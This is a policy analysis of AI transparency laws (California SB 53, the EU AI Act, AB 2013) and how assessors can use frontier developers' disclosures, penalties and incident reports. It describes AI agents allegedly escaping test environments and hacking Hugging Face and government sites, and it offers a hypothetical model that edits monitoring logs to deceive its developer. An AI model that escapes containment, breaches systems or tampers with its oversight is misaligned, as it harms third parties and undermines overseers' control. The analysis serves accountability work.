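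Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction. An assessor can get much the same information by comparing the texts, if someone has saved the old ones. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label, and Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework. Assessors should therefore keep dated copies of everything they cite.

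### Transparency reports and system cards

When a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, its transparency report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Almost none of this helps to assess risk. Large frontier developers must also include information that does help: summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks.

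A company can put all this in a system card, which the leading developers already issued. The statute requires summaries but does not require them to include a method, a sample size or a margin of error. Two cards could therefore both comply but differ greatly in their value as evidence. The table sorts invented examples of statements a card might contain.

| Invented statement | What an assessor could do with it |
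|---|---|
| "The model remains below our critical threshold for biological risk." | Report it as the company's conclusion. It gives no method or result to weigh. |
| "Novices with the model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, and those with only the internet completed 25 per cent (30 people in each group)." | Use it as evidence from the company. It has a method, a sample and a result, but the assessor would still want to know how hard the tasks were and how much individual scores varied. |
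| "The model escaped its sandbox in 3 of 500 attempts." | Use it as evidence from the company and calculate the uncertainty. |
| "An outside laboratory tested the model before release." | Report that an outsider took part. Without the laboratory's findings, this doesn't support the company's view of the risk. |
| "An outside laboratory repeated the novice study and has published its own results." | Read the laboratory's report and cite that, after checking who paid for the work and what access the testers had. |
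| "Our new safeguards greatly reduce misuse." | Report it as the company's conclusion. |

The sandbox statement is more useful because it includes a sample size. Three escapes in 500 attempts is a rate of 0.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.7 per cent if the attempts were independent. An assessor could compare that with another company's result, or with the same company's result a year later. An assessor could not make these comparisons if the card had only the word "rarely" in place of these figures.

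*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows which of these details companies published voluntarily before SB 53 took effect. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Two team members scored every item independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

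Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risk. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Only IBM released enough code and detail for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. SB 53 should increase the number of companies that publish risk test results at release, because it requires large frontier developers to summarise their results. It doesn't require them to release the code or detail an outsider would need to repeat a test.

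No company adequately disclosed its train-test overlap, meaning how many of a test's questions also appear in the model's training data. A model that has seen the questions can score well from memory. International assessors often cite benchmark scores, but they can't reliably tell from a system card or through SB 53 how much of a score is due to this overlap.

The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this overstates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues replaced or changed all but nine of the 100 indicators, making several stricter. Only seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, down from 14. Still, some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

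The average is also a poor guide to the models that matter most to an assessment of catastrophic risk. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, for a model that it said cost $10 million in total. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. The companies whose models probably used the most training compute were the most secretive about it.

### Documents published under the EU's Code of Practice

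Signatories of the Code of Practice give their safety frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office. The Code asks them to publish shortened versions only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code also encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the more basic documentation that the AI Act requires.

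An assessor can treat a signatory's published summary much like a system card. A missing summary doesn't show that the company has no risk assessment or that the assessment was bad, since the company may have decided that publication was unnecessary. These summaries would add most for companies that SB 53 does not cover, because California already requires the large frontier developers to publish similar material.

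The Code is stricter than SB 53 about revisions in one respect. Signatories must include a changelog with each framework update, explaining how and why the framework changed, and must provide the update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu points out that the office therefore has the data to measure silent changes at every signatory. But a changelog can meet the requirement with a general phrase, such as a statement that some safeguards are now less prescriptive. Phrases like this account for many of the partly announced changes in his study.

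The 2025 index offers a tempting statistic in the Code's favour, since signatories scored 11.2 points higher than non-signatories on average. Wan and colleagues count eight signatories, including xAI, which signed only part of the Code, and five non-signatories. They don't credit the Code with the difference, because it came out midway through their study and the penalties were not yet in force. (Bommasani, who co-led the index, also helped to write the Code.)

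The comparison is fragile in any case, because it covers so few companies that one unusually open firm on either side can determine the result. The 11.2-point gap and the overall average imply averages of about 45 for signatories and 34 for non-signatories. Without IBM, the signatories' average drops to about 38 and the gap to four points. If AI21 Labs, the one high scorer among the non-signatories, is removed instead, the gap becomes much wider than 11 points.

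### Summaries of training data

The training-data summaries that the EU requires must follow the AI Office template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The template covers the main kinds of data source, the use of web crawlers and the removal of illegal content. Providers must post the summary on their website and wherever they publicly distribute the model, by the day the model reaches the EU market. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* that the template is only a minimum and requires less detail about licensed data.

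*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposed a way to judge these summaries, and the first results are poor. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that GPT-5.6 Luna had a summary but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

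The lab later counted 80 summaries for its page *GPAI Training Transparency*, and again criticised them as vague, incomplete and hard to find. Citing a press report, it adds that the AI Office is investigating compliance. A missing summary doesn't prove a breach, because the model may share a pre-training run with an older one and so still be in the EU's transition period. Outsiders usually can't tell which models come from which run, so they can't easily work out how many companies are late.

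California's own training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, the approximate number of data points, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, whether the company bought or licensed it, and how the company used synthetic data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that industry objected that the bill would expose trade secrets. Legislators then reduced "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and accepted general ranges instead of exact counts. A company can therefore protect its secrets by keeping its summary general, without redacting anything.

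The first documents confirm this. OpenAI posted a short text saying that it uses public data, synthetic data, and data from partners, users and human trainers. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including those in advertising, YouTube and Gemini, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some information about how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. A fourth developer, xAI, sued to block the law.

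They trace the problem to three gaps. Laws often require less information than their goals demand (the specification gap). Authorities have weak means of making companies comply or checking their disclosures (the enforcement gap). Even accurate information may not change how companies behave (the impact gap). The argument is conceptual, with a few examples, so it can't show how common each failure is.

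Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model was trained on the questions in a chemistry benchmark. A company's statement that it used "publicly available web data" doesn't help, because the benchmark may or may not be on the pages it collected. The assessor would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a question and learn whether it was in the training data. No current law requires companies to provide this. The assessor would also have to trust the answer, since confirming it requires access to the data itself. Testing the finished model isn't conclusive either, because models can reproduce a passage word for word even when it was not in their training data.

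The impact gap is less of a problem for international assessors. Shen and colleagues worry that consumers will not understand long technical disclosures or will have no better product to choose. They recommend designing disclosures for intermediaries, such as academics and journalists, who can interpret them for others. An international panel of scientists is such an intermediary and could use documents too technical for most consumers. However, the present summaries are mostly too vague for either consumers or intermediaries.

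### Whether the laws produced anything new

The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged it too early to assess the effects of these laws, which was reasonable because it stopped collecting evidence before California's SB 53 took effect. The UN panel's preliminary report came out six months after SB 53 took effect, but it relied on developer evidence such as benchmark scores, which companies had long published voluntarily.

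An assessor's citation of a 2026 system card doesn't on its own show that the law made a difference, because the company might have published the same card anyway. The main objection to this approach is that the laws may only have written down what leading developers were already doing.

The California Legislature found that publishing safety frameworks was already standard practice among the major developers, and justified SB 53 partly by saying that the developers' reporting was uneven. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the stricter proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

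By Zhu's stricter count, 60 per cent of material changes were silent in the three accounted-for revisions that companies completed before the duties began on 1 January 2026, and 67 per cent were silent in the five completed after that date. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse, but there is no sign in these figures that requiring a justification made revisions easier to follow.

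The content of individual frameworks did change. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and strengthened 13, while weakening, removing or relocating 11. xAI, by contrast, weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments between December 2025 and June 2026, while strengthening ten and adding ten. It published no account of the revision. That is hard to reconcile with SB 53's duty to justify a material modification, although the statute does not define "material modification" and Zhu does not claim that xAI broke the law. European rules may also have affected what companies write. For example, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, and the Code of Practice lists it as a systemic risk.

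The objection is weakest for training data. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the five basic properties of their data, such as its size or mix of languages, and OpenAI met only one of 12 indicators on how it acquired its data. So far, the laws have produced EU summaries and AB 2013 documents that are mostly new, though many are poor.

Writing existing practice into law can also be worthwhile, because companies can drop a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient. Meta's score on the transparency index fell by 29 points in a year and Mistral's by 37. Tougher indicators explain part of these drops, but some companies also stopped publishing facts they had once disclosed. An annual assessment needs comparable information each year. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish at least a summary of their risk assessments and results for each new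 frontier model they deploy. These summaries would be much more useful to assessors if they also had to include the method and sample size, which a company that has run a proper test will already know.

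## Penalties for false statements and the accuracy of disclosures

Developers write the published documents themselves, so an assessor who cites one needs to know the penalty for lying in it. In California, a large frontier developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk. The European Commission can fine a company hundreds of times more, but its clearest power to punish false information applies to the answers companies give to its questions, and assessors don't normally see those answers. Both systems are less effective against a document that is accurate but omits the worst result.

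### Fines in California

California's SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a false or misleading claim that is sincere but careless is still illegal.

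SB 53's penalty clause is narrower than its ban on false statements, because it covers only large frontier developers. They are liable if they make a forbidden statement, fail to publish or send a compliant document, fail to report an incident, or fail to comply with their own framework. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue that lies about its model's biological risks therefore breaks the law but faces no penalty under SB 53.

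According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI was large. If this is right, the penalty clause, which covers only large developers, did not apply to xAI at the time.

The attorney general might be able to sue a smaller developer under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so a lie that violates SB 53 could arguably count as an unlawful practice. A court would have to accept that argument, and the penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are much lower, at $2,500 per violation.

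Legislators softened the bill before passing it, adding a good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. There is a reasonable case for the exception, since a statement about catastrophic risk is often a forecast from limited tests. If a company faced a heavy fine whenever an honest forecast turned out wrong, its lawyers would remove the forecasts. But the exception also makes cases harder to prove, because the state may need internal messages and test records to show what staff knew.

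It excuses only statements, however. A company that fails to follow its framework cannot escape the penalty by showing that it meant well.

### Fines in Europe, New York and Illinois

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have intentionally or negligently breached its duties under the Act, refused a request for information or for access to a model, or answered a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. The word "incomplete" means the Commission can fine a provider for leaving something out.

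The article does not mention false public statements about a model's risks. But the Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, so a provider that published a false summary would probably breach that duty and risk the full fine. Published summaries of safety frameworks and Model Reports come from the voluntary Code of Practice. If a signatory falsified one, the Commission would probably have to show that the company had also breached a legal duty, such as the duty to assess systemic risks. The Commission could also formally ask the company about the published claim and punish a false answer. European consumer law might apply too, if the claim misled customers.

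The EU's heaviest and clearest penalties for false information apply mostly to material in the AI Office's files. The accuracy of the risk assessments that an international assessor can read and cite depends more on California's $1 million penalty.

Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect, the state's attorney general will also be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which can be a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois SB 315 differs from both laws mainly in its outside audits, which make a false statement easier to find.

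### The expected cost of a false statement

In the simplest model of deterrence, the expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. The table applies this to a company with $20 billion in annual revenue and a 5 per cent chance of detection. The 5 per cent is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Expected penalty |
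|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 0.005% | $50,000 |
| SB 53 before the cut, per violation | $10 million | 0.05% | $500,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | $150,000 |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | $30 million |

If an honest risk report delayed the company's next launch by one day and cost it 1 per cent of that day's revenue, the company would lose about $550,000, eleven times the expected Californian penalty. California would have to catch more than half of such lies for the fine alone to make lying unprofitable. The EU would need to catch only about one in a thousand if it imposed the maximum fine.

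This comparison exaggerates the difference in two ways. First, the figures are maximums, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so a first fine would probably be far below $600 million. Second, California's $1 million cap applies to each violation, so the total penalty could be higher, though SB 53 does not define how to count violations. If a company repeats one false claim in a system card, a safety framework and a blog post, a court might find one violation or three.

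The calculation also leaves out every cost except the fine. Customers may leave, staff may resign, and investors who relied on the false statement may sue. If exposure would cost the company 1 per cent of its annual revenue, the expected loss with a 5 per cent chance of detection is $10 million, or 200 times the expected Californian penalty. A court order could cost even more if it stopped the company from testing or training a model until its safeguards improved.

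These other consequences probably provide most of the deterrence against false statements in California. But they depend on someone discovering the lie, and they are least reliable when the lie is technical. For example, few customers would change supplier because a confidence interval was wrong.

### Omission, selective testing and vague wording

A company can give readers a wrong impression without writing anything false. In the hypothetical study from the opening section, novices with the model's help completed 40 per cent of tasks correctly, and those without it completed 25 per cent. Suppose the company had also run an earlier trial, in which the group with the model scored 60 per cent.

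If the company published 30 per cent instead of 40, the statement would be false, and the participants' scores would prove it. If it published the second trial accurately but wrote that "our testing found a modest effect", the statement would probably be misleading, because readers would assume "our testing" meant all of the company's testing.

Suppose instead that the company described the second trial precisely but never mentioned the first. The transparency report must summarise the assessments made under the company's framework, so omitting a formal trial could make the report non-compliant, and the maximum penalty for that is the same as for a lie. The company could reply that the first trial was a pilot outside the framework. Whether it had to disclose the worst result might then depend on how its own staff had labelled the trial.

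Selective testing is even harder to punish. SB 53 does not require any particular test, so a company that suspects its model would do badly with expert coaching can test it only with novices. It then has no bad result to hide, and everything it publishes may be true.

Vague wording is safer still for the company. If it says the model gives "no significant help", the attorney general has to prove what "significant" meant before proving that the claim was false. A statement that 30 people completed 40 per cent of the tasks is much riskier to invent, since a single spreadsheet could disprove it. Precise claims are already more useful to an assessor, who can reasonably give them a little more weight because they are riskier to fake.

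The penalty for breaking a framework may encourage companies to write vague ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, points out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what a framework must promise. A company could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version. Companies that make specific promises and leave them in their frameworks are the most exposed to penalties. Zhu's study of revisions found at least one threshold whose number had been removed, though competition or changes in the science could also explain such edits.

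### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned this kind of wording. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The framework called for safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

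OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the point in the model's system card. OpenAI had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxies.

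The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

If the critics' reading is correct, OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, and the good-faith exception would not help. OpenAI could still use the ambiguity to argue that it had complied. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not require them to treat a safety framework that way. OpenAI may also have had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days if the clarification in the system card changed what the framework required, but not if it only explained the existing meaning.

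The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint is therefore an allegation that OpenAI disputes, and an assessor should not cite it as a proven violation. Outsiders can still use a published framework to check a company's conduct, as the Midas Project did when it found the apparent discrepancy by comparing two public documents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

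On 16 November, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court under a different set of laws. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. Bonta's main example is the Hugging Face intrusion.

The suit has two legal grounds. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes as harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither Reuters nor Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*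 mentions a claim under SB 53.

These laws may fit the facts better than SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, the state would have to connect OpenAI's assurances about its test environment to a possible disaster on the scale that the law defines. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. CBS News reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI told the public it tested under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

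#### Twenty-seven incidents and more than eighty

The complaint's most important allegation for assessors, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, is that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the suit but had told investigators of more than 80. If both figures are right and use the same definition, a researcher who relied on OpenAI's public reports would have known about a third of the incidents at most.

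The 80 incidents in the larger figure were not necessarily all successful attacks by agents. Some may have been minor, and the news reports do not explain how OpenAI or the state decided what to count. However, the complaint describes several serious incidents, including unauthorised access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June and an escape during a training run on 20 September. In the September case, OpenAI allegedly detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

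The gap between 27 and 80 is an omission and doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI said anything false. SB 53 does not require a company to publish every loss of control, and California's emergency office had already decided that even the Hugging Face intrusion fell below its reporting threshold. The state's deception case would be stronger if it could show that OpenAI had presented its public list as complete. Reuters reports that on 16 September OpenAI promised to err on the side of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Bonta could argue that the company fell short of that promise, and OpenAI could answer that two months was too little time to investigate and publish dozens of old cases.

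The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI told the state. In its complaint, as quoted by Johnson (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*), the state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told Myrow (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*) that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

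OpenAI said in a press statement that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agency paraphrases the company as also saying that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that has been identified by every major AI lab". This is a fair complaint about equal treatment, though Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

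No court has ruled on any of these claims. An assessor can report that California alleges the 80 incidents and that the number reportedly came from OpenAI, but should not list the incidents as confirmed.

#### What the suit could produce

The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted a violation for every person a misleading statement reached, the total could be billions of dollars. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models.

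Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and safeguards, and that discovery (the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence) could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could be very valuable to international assessors, because filings and trial exhibits are often public. But Myrow notes that the parties may settle before trial. Courts also let companies keep trade secrets under seal, and even if the case succeeds, the evidence may come years after the models it concerns.

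### Whistleblowers

The attorney general can punish a false statement only after someone notices it. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, tips from employees and its own suspicions. Tips from employees are especially important because outsiders cannot see unpublished trials.

LawAI finds that California law protects any employee from retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of SB 53 to the authorities, such as a misleading statement in a system card, an unreported critical safety incident or a breach of the company's framework. The report can turn out to be wrong, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it. Someone who knew about the hypothetical 60 per cent trial could therefore tell the attorney general that the company had hidden it.

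SB 53's protection is narrower for employees who see a danger but no breach of the law. It then protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, so under the statute's wording a danger to 49 people would not qualify. LawAI warns that employees may stay silent because they cannot easily tell whether they are covered and whether a risk is large enough.

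Many of the people who test models for dangerous behaviour are contractors or work for outside evaluation firms. An analysis for the California Legislature records that legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections, and outside evaluation firms are not covered either. A contractor who finds that a system card misreports the results may therefore have to choose between reporting it and getting the next contract.

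Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except that it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. If the company punishes a covered employee for speaking up, the employee can sue. The rest of SB 53 gives private individuals no such right, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) points out.

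The rules of proof favour the employee. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This burden of proof deters retaliation more than the state's fine does, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000, or 0.002 per cent of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

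SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not give international assessors direct access to them. An employee who sent documents to Bengio's team or the UN panel would probably not be protected. Before accepting any documents, an assessor should tell the employee to get legal advice.

### Audits and official tests

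Audits can find false statements without an employee risking their job. From 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires large developers to have a yearly outside audit. An auditor who could read the test logs would have a good chance of finding the 60 per cent trial, even if no employee complained. An audit's usefulness depends heavily on what the company must show the auditor. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework might see nothing wrong with a test that the framework did not require. The company may also choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

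Two Californian bills addressed the quality of outside checks. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary and gave developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it did not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Neither bill would therefore have had the same effect as Illinois's mandatory audits.

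The AI Office can also test a model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this when the documents a provider has supplied are not enough to judge compliance, or when the office needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. In the hypothetical case, those experts could repeat the novice study with their own participants. A repeated study can show whether the company's test gave the right answer, even when an audit has already shown that the company reported the test accurately.

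Better detection does not fully make up for a low fine. If audits raised the chance of catching the $20 billion company from 5 to 50 per cent, its expected penalty under SB 53 would rise to $500,000, still slightly less than the $550,000 it saved by avoiding a one-day delay. Under the EU's ceiling, the expected penalty would rise to $300 million. The Commission would still need enough skilled testers to reach that detection rate, and would have to use its powers on companies that appear to be complying as well as on those already in trouble.

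## California's confidential incident reports and who may receive them

California also holds evidence that audits and official tests don't produce, in the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers file with Cal OES. Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, specifies what an incident report must contain and who may receive it. International assessors are not on the list. They could get a report through a few indirect routes, but each requires several officials to agree, and a scientist might still learn very little from the report.

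### The four items in a report

The California Legislature requires the reporting form to cover the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

Suppose a model is writing code for its developer's own researchers and, during one task, edits the activity logs that the developer uses to monitor it. The developer decides that this deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, so it has to report. Its whole report might look like this:

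- Date: 3 March 2027.
- Reason: the model deceived its developer to subvert monitoring, which demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.
- Description: the model edited activity logs during a coding task. Staff found the edits and restored the logs.
- Internal use: yes.

This report would probably comply with the law, and a scientist who read it would learn that an event of this kind had happened once. But the four items do not include the model's name, its instructions, the tools it had, how long the edits went unnoticed, whether anyone could reproduce them or how many similar tasks the model had done. If it had done 200, the observed rate of log-editing would be 0.5 per cent, and the company should probably stop using the model. If it had done two million, either the failure would be very rare or the monitor would be missing most cases.

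The reports are deliberately brief. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) give the purpose of reporting as keeping public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a full technical account would take longer to arrive. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes a more ambitious case for mandatory reporting, arguing that observing real incidents can resolve empirical disagreements about AI. Reports with only the four items would do little to resolve them.

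Section 22757.13 gives Cal OES no express power to demand more detail. The attorney general can issue a subpoena, but that is a slow and adversarial way to find out how many tasks a model had done. He subpoenaed OpenAI this autumn, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Deadlines and review

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be a police force or a public safety agency. The urgent notice may therefore go to an office with no AI experience, and Cal OES may receive its report up to two weeks later.

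The law does not define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to settle their own definition. KQED reports that OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own testing until days after the intrusion ended. If an incident like that were reportable, the 15 days might run from the first odd entry in the developer's logs, or from when its staff confirmed that their model was responsible, which would give the company an incentive to investigate slowly.

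In early 2026 Cal OES offered only interim contact details for reports, according to Mondaq. It now has a secure portal, which it describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public, but the law sets no standard for the review, so the office could meet its duty by reading the four items and filing them. Still, it seems to be hiring people who could do more, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study with Ziosi, has joined it.

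### The transmission clause

Either Cal OES or the attorney general may send a report "to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but they may still send a report that contains a trade secret.

The clause listing who may receive reports does not mention researchers, foreign governments or international bodies. "State agencies" most naturally means California's own, which would exclude even New York's new AI office. The clause does not expressly forbid sharing reports with others, but courts often treat a list of permitted recipients as complete, and a state office needs legal authority for what it does with confidential filings. If Cal OES sent a report to Bengio's team or the UN panel, its lawyers would struggle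 to identify a provision that allowed it.

This omission affects governments as well as scientists. Ziosi and her co-authors expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. California's complaint against OpenAI includes unauthorised access to data from Australian government websites. If a similar future incident met SB 53's definition, the clause would authorise Cal OES to send the report to the US federal government but not to the Australian government.

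The clause also covers fewer documents than the public-records exemption that follows it. The table compares the three kinds of confidential record.

| Record | May officials transmit it under the clause? | Exempt from public-records requests? | Special limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| Covered employee's whistleblower report | Yes | Yes | None stated |
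| Internal-use summary | Not mentioned | Yes | Only personnel with a specific need to know |

Internal-use summaries would probably interest an assessor most, because they concern models the public has never seen. Large frontier developers must file them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. A good summary might report that an unreleased model had doubled the speed of the company's research, or that the company's monitors had caught 49 of 50 planted sabotage attempts. But the law prescribes no format, so a summary might contain only the company's conclusion that the risk was low.

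Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict these summaries to "personnel" with a specific need to know. That would include a state official handling an emergency at the company, but almost certainly not a scientist compiling next year's review of the evidence, because "personnel" suggests staff and the scientist's need is general.

The need-to-know rule probably covers only the summaries, because it sits in the subdivision about them. But its wording applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", and the log-editing report above has "yes" beside internal use. On a literal reading, that incident report would fall under this stricter rule as well as the transmission clause. A cautious official might therefore apply the rule to both summaries and incident reports about internal use.

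The Legislature is the most useful recipient for outsiders because its committees hold public hearings. In August, one committee questioned Cal OES about the Hugging Face intrusion. If legislators had received a report and discussed its non-secret facts there, assessors could cite the hearing. The developer can also release its own copy at any time, because the restrictions apply to the state.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists nine measures that Governor Newsom recommended in November. None would add a recipient for incident reports, so assessors would still not have access to them. One would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who might then tell the state about problems that a company had left out of its reports.

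### Does the public-records exemption forbid disclosure?

The California Public Records Act gives people a right to inspect state agencies' records unless an exemption applies. SB 53 exempts all three kinds of record in the table, so a scientist who requests an incident report has no right to it. The exemption does not settle whether Cal OES may share a report voluntarily.

The Public Records Act's own exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold a record, but the agency may still release it to the public unless another law prohibits that. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the Act and does not itself make releasing one an offence. Taken alone, this exemption removes the public's right to demand a report but does not forbid Cal OES to release one.

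Another law may prohibit Cal OES from disclosing the reports to the public. The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES leads. Under the centre's statute, Cal OES records "shall not be disclosed to the public" if express provisions of the Public Records Act exempt them, if other law prohibits their disclosure, or if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. Cal OES could argue that this requires it to withhold incident reports, rather than merely allowing it to.

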